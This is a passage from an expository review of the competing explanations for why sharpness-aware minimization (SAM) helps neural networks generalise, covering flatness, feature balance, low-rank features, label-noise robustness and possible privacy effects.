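Sharpness barely predicted which models would do well, even though their error rates varied widely. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2% among the ImageNet transformers. The BERT models had similar scores on MNLI itself, but their error on one set of trickier sentence pairs ranged from about 45% to 95%.

The learning rate plausibly explains the CLIP result. Higher learning rates gave flatter networks, but they also moved the weights further from pretrained features that worked well on unfamiliar images. Sharpness reflected the learning rate, and a high learning rate helps in some settings and hurts in others.

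Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that this also affects earlier studies, which often varied batch size, momentum or weight decay. Like the learning rate, these can change the amount of gradient noise, so the correlations in those studies may reflect one underlying trend.

The strongest support for flatness came from the CIFAR-10 ResNets. Among models trained with the same augmentation and Mixup settings, flatter ones clearly did better, and the pattern failed only across models with different settings. Comparisons of SAM with SGD usually keep the rest of the recipe fixed, so the poor overall correlations are good evidence against a general rule that flatter models do better, but weaker evidence against flatness as the reason for SAM's gain within one recipe.

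A simple model shows why a single measure of sharpness may not work everywhere. Suppose a network predicts from a weighted sum of its inputs, and each coefficient is the product of two weights. With uncorrelated inputs and a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' sizes and worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. Coefficients of (3, 0) are therefore flatter than (2, 2) on the average-case measure, with a sharpness of 3 against 4, but sharper on the worst-case measure, with 3 against 2. The sum is the better guide when few inputs matter, and the maximum is better when many do. Even with the right measure for the data, τ was only about 0.8.

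*Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) defends flatness by arguing that such counterexamples are rare in practice. It cites the 40-measure comparison by Jiang and colleagues, its own experiments and the success of SAM. But SAM's success can't count as evidence here, because the dispute is over whether flatness explains it.

Fan and colleagues found sharper but better minima when they trained networks on more data, so they doubt that searching for flatness is the best way to improve generalisation. They concede that changing the optimizer alone may not be enough to reach the good sharp minima, which could be why flat ones have looked like the best option.

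### When the flattest network memorises

Correlations can't settle whether minimising sharpness improves generalisation. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this more directly, using a task simple enough to work out what the flattest solutions look like. An input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100 examples using SAM with a batch size of one, and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

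| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without biases, which are numbers added to each neuron's input, a low trace keeps the weights small, and the flattest solutions provably generalise once the number of examples is somewhat larger than the number of inputs. SAM reached perfect test accuracy, but so did gradient descent with weight decay, which does not target sharpness.

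With biases, the network can give each training example its own neuron, which stays off for every other input. Such a network fits all 100 examples and outputs zero for the other billion or so possible inputs. It is nevertheless one of the flattest solutions. For a perfect fit under squared loss,

trace of H = (2/n) · Σ ‖∇f(x_i)‖², summed over the n training examples

where ∇f(x_i) is the gradient of the network's output on example i with respect to the weights. No perfect fit on this task can have a trace below 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorising network reaches that minimum. So does a network with four active neurons, one for each combination of the first two inputs, which is right on every possible input. The trace can't separate them because it depends only on the training examples.

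In the experiment with biases, SAM found a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse. Its test performance started to decline after 4,000 epochs. This result fits poorly with Chang and Khanna's stability analysis, which suggests that SAM should readily leave solutions that memorise examples separately.

In the network with layer normalisation, which divides a layer's output by its length, a memorising solution and a perfectly general one are again equally flat, but SAM generalised almost perfectly. SAM might have lowered the trace just by enlarging the first layer's weights, since the normalisation cancels the effect of their size, so Wen and colleagues repeated the run with a limit on those weights. The result was the same. Something about SAM besides low sharpness must have led it to the better solution, and they don't know what.

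These results come from tiny networks on an artificial task, so they don't show how often this happens in practice, but they rule out a theory of generalisation based on the trace alone.

### Learning the harder feature

The kind of feature that SAM learns may help explain the gains that flatness alone does not. SGD tends to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label and neglect others, a tendency called simplicity bias. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, tested whether SAM reduces this bias.

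They used four image datasets where two features each predict the training label. In Waterbirds, for example, water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. They trained networks with SGD or SAM, then fitted a new final layer to identify just one feature, using data in which the two were unrelated. The new layer's error shows how well the network had learned that feature.

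| Dataset | Harder feature | Test error, SGD → SAM | Error on the harder feature, SGD → SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Gender | 4.7% → 4.3% | 20.9% → 15.1% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 5.2% → 4.6% | 21.8% → 19.7% |
| CIFAR-MNIST | CIFAR image | 0.1% → 0.0% | 12.7% → 10.2% |
| FMNIST-MNIST | Clothing image | 0.5% → 0.0% | 11.6% → 10.5% |

SAM's advantage was larger on the harder feature than on the ordinary test set on all four datasets. The improvement was clear for CelebA and CIFAR-MNIST, but for the other two it was about as large as the variation between runs or smaller.

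To find the cause, Springer and colleagues built a small network that keeps an easy and a hard feature separate until the last layer, and perturbed only that layer. Suppose both features have a last-layer weight of 1, and for one example the easy feature contributes 4 to the correct answer and the hard one contributes 1. SAM's perturbation lowers the easy feature's weight more because that feature contributes more. With ρ = 0.5, the easy feature's weight falls to 0.51 and the hard one's to 0.88.

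This has two effects on the next gradient. The hard feature's share of the update grows, because each feature's gradient is proportional to its last-layer weight. The example also counts for more, because the network is less confident about it, which raises the factor that multiplies its gradient from 0.007 to 0.050. Imposing either effect by hand, without SAM, helped the network learn the hard feature better, and imposing both matched SAM.

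That intervention is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation with sharpness, but it comes from the artificial task. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the researchers confirmed that SAM weights the examples more evenly, but could not measure the effect on how fast the model learns each feature.

Moon and colleagues show how depth can produce a similar preference. Their clearest theorem covers a version of SAM that moves every weight by the same amount ρ. In a three-layer network with a single training example, the feature that wins in the long run is the one with the largest value of

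μ · (α − ρ)

where μ is the feature's size and α its starting weight in each layer, provided α is above ρ. Take features of size 1 and 2 with starting weights of 0.5 and 0.3. Without a perturbation, the values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the larger feature wins. With ρ = 0.2 they are 0.3 and 0.2, and the smaller one wins. In a one-layer network, SAM has no such effect.

The loss in this model has no minimum, so SAM's bias toward the smaller feature can't come from settling in a flatter minimum. Whether this bias helps depends on the data, because the smaller feature may carry useful additional information or only noise.

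Chang and Khanna, by contrast, argue that SAM itself has a simplicity bias, but they use "simple" differently. For Springer and colleagues, a simple network relies on one easy feature, while for Chang and Khanna it uses patterns that many examples share instead of memorising each example. Many examples can also share a harder feature, so SAM could favour both easy and harder features.

### Low-rank features

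SAM also makes a network's internal features vary in fewer independent directions. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023) counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in a layer's output. At a layer halfway through one large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the number was 387 with standard training and 250 with SAM. They found lower counts with SAM in nearly all the networks they tested, although one layer of a network with a different design needed 301 directions with standard training and 477 with SAM.

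In a two-layer ReLU network, they traced this to a part of SAM's update that lowers the input to every active neuron, which switches some neurons off for all the training examples. With 100 neurons and the largest radius, only ten remained active. Switched-off neurons explained only part of the reduction in a deeper ResNet, and in a vision transformer most of the reduction came from the attention layers.

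Low-rank features vary in fewer directions, which might make a model simpler and help it generalise better. To test this, researchers forced low rank without SAM by adding a narrow layer at the end of each half of a model that matches photographs with captions, which they then fine-tuned. SAM had reduced the model's two matching errors by 4.7 and 3.0 percentage points. Without SAM, the narrow layers reduced one error from 23.3% to 22.7% and raised the other from 22.2% to 22.9%.

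The effect of the radius also counts against this explanation. A larger ρ always lowered the rank on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet, but test error fell only up to a point and then rose again. Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that low rank is a useful side effect rather than the cause of SAM's better generalisation. It is useful, for instance, because the features take less memory to store and less time to search.

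This doesn't contradict the finding about harder features. A network can drop redundant directions and still make a second useful feature easier to read.

### Wrong labels and early training

SAM's largest gains over SGD come when some training labels are wrong. Foret and colleagues expected some benefit because wrong labels distort the training loss surface, and weights that tolerate small shifts should be less affected. But Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that test accuracy with wrong labels peaks long before the loss converges, so the flatness of the final minimum can't explain the peak.

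Another possible explanation is based on how much each example contributes to the gradient, rather than on flatness. Networks usually learn correctly labelled examples first. As the loss on those examples shrinks, so does their gradient, and the mislabelled examples come to dominate the total.

In a linear model, a separate SAM perturbation for each example lowers that example's score for its given label by ρ times the length of the input vector. Suppose this reduction is 1, a correctly labelled example has a score of 2, and a mislabelled example from the same true class has a score of −2.

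| Quantity | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient weight of the correctly labelled example | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| Gradient weight of the mislabelled example | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Net push towards the wrong label on a feature both share | 0.762 | 0.684 |

SAM more than doubles the influence of the correctly labelled example but raises that of the mislabelled one by only 8%. *Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (Luong, Nguyen and Tran, 2024) added the last step, which explains how SAM can slow the learning of wrong labels even though it enlarges both examples' gradients.

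This reweighting also occurs in deep networks, but Baek and colleagues found that it contributes little there. They separated the error in the predictions from the Jacobian, as Functional SAM does. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and recorded the best test accuracy during each run.

| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
| SAM's perturbation in the error only | 54.13% |
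| SGD with penalties on the last layer's weights and inputs | 60.8% |
| SAM's perturbation in the Jacobian only | 69.17% |
| Full SAM | 69.47% |

Perturbing only the Jacobian kept nearly all of SAM's gain. In a two-layer linear network, this perturbation approximately penalises large last-layer weights and large inputs to that layer. Keeping both small limits the network's confidence, so correctly labelled examples keep some loss and continue to influence the gradient. Adding those penalties to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain.

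All the accuracies are low because the runs used no augmentation and a constant learning rate. With correct labels, the same penalties improved SGD's accuracy by only about 1 point, while SAM was 8 points ahead. The mechanism therefore partly explains SAM's resistance to wrong labels but explains little of its gains on clean data.

Luong and colleagues looked at individual gradient entries in deep networks trained on data with 50% wrong labels. SAM shrank 35% to 45% of the entries, and late in training these closely matched the gradient contributions from mislabelled examples. When they restored those entries to their SGD values, the network memorised nearly 80% of the wrong labels, compared with about 30% under SAM. Accuracy on correctly labelled examples stayed about the same. Their results don't conflict with those of Baek and colleagues, because a change in the Jacobian could also shrink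 these entries.

### Telling the explanations apart

Luo and colleagues attribute SAM's benefit to lower gradient variance, citing generalisation bounds that depend on this variance along the whole training path. On their account, SAM could therefore help even if the final minimum isn't flat, although they still consider lower curvature late in training part of the benefit.

Each explanation makes a prediction that the others do not:

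| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Flatter final weights | Other ways of lowering the same curvature should give the same gain | Penalising the Hessian's trace helped little; penalising its Gauss-Newton part helped on ImageNet |
| Lower gradient variance | The gain should shrink when the perturbation comes from other examples | It did with ResNets on CIFAR |
| Balanced features | The gain should be largest on features that the training labels don't require | Clear on two of four datasets |
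| Low-rank features | Forcing low rank should work as well as SAM | It did not |
| Smaller last-layer weights and inputs | Penalising them should help with wrong labels but hardly at all with correct ones | It did, but recovered only half of the gain |

More than one of these mechanisms could operate in the same training run. The balanced-feature account fits the improvement on ImageNet-R, where artistic renderings of objects make some familiar visual cues unreliable. It fits less well with the uneven results Wang and colleagues found on unfamiliar image domains.

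The explanations also lead to different predictions about privacy. Membership inference attacks are attempts to determine whether a particular example was in the training set, often by checking whether the model fits it unusually well. Baek and colleagues found that SAM leaves a higher loss on correctly labelled training examples than SGD does at a comparable stage of training, which should make those examples harder to identify.

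Moon and colleagues, however, cite a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues that found SAM better than gradient descent at capturing atypical patterns, and suggest that SAM's early reliance on minor features may be the reason. Learning a pattern that only a few training examples contain could improve accuracy on rare test cases but also expose those examples. SAM could therefore both generalise better and leak more about unusual people or records.

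That risk is inferred from what SAM learns, since neither the higher training losses nor the theory of minor features measures leakage. Researchers could test it directly by attacking SAM and SGD models trained on the same data. They would need to score typical and unusual examples separately, because an average could hide a leak that affects only a few examples.
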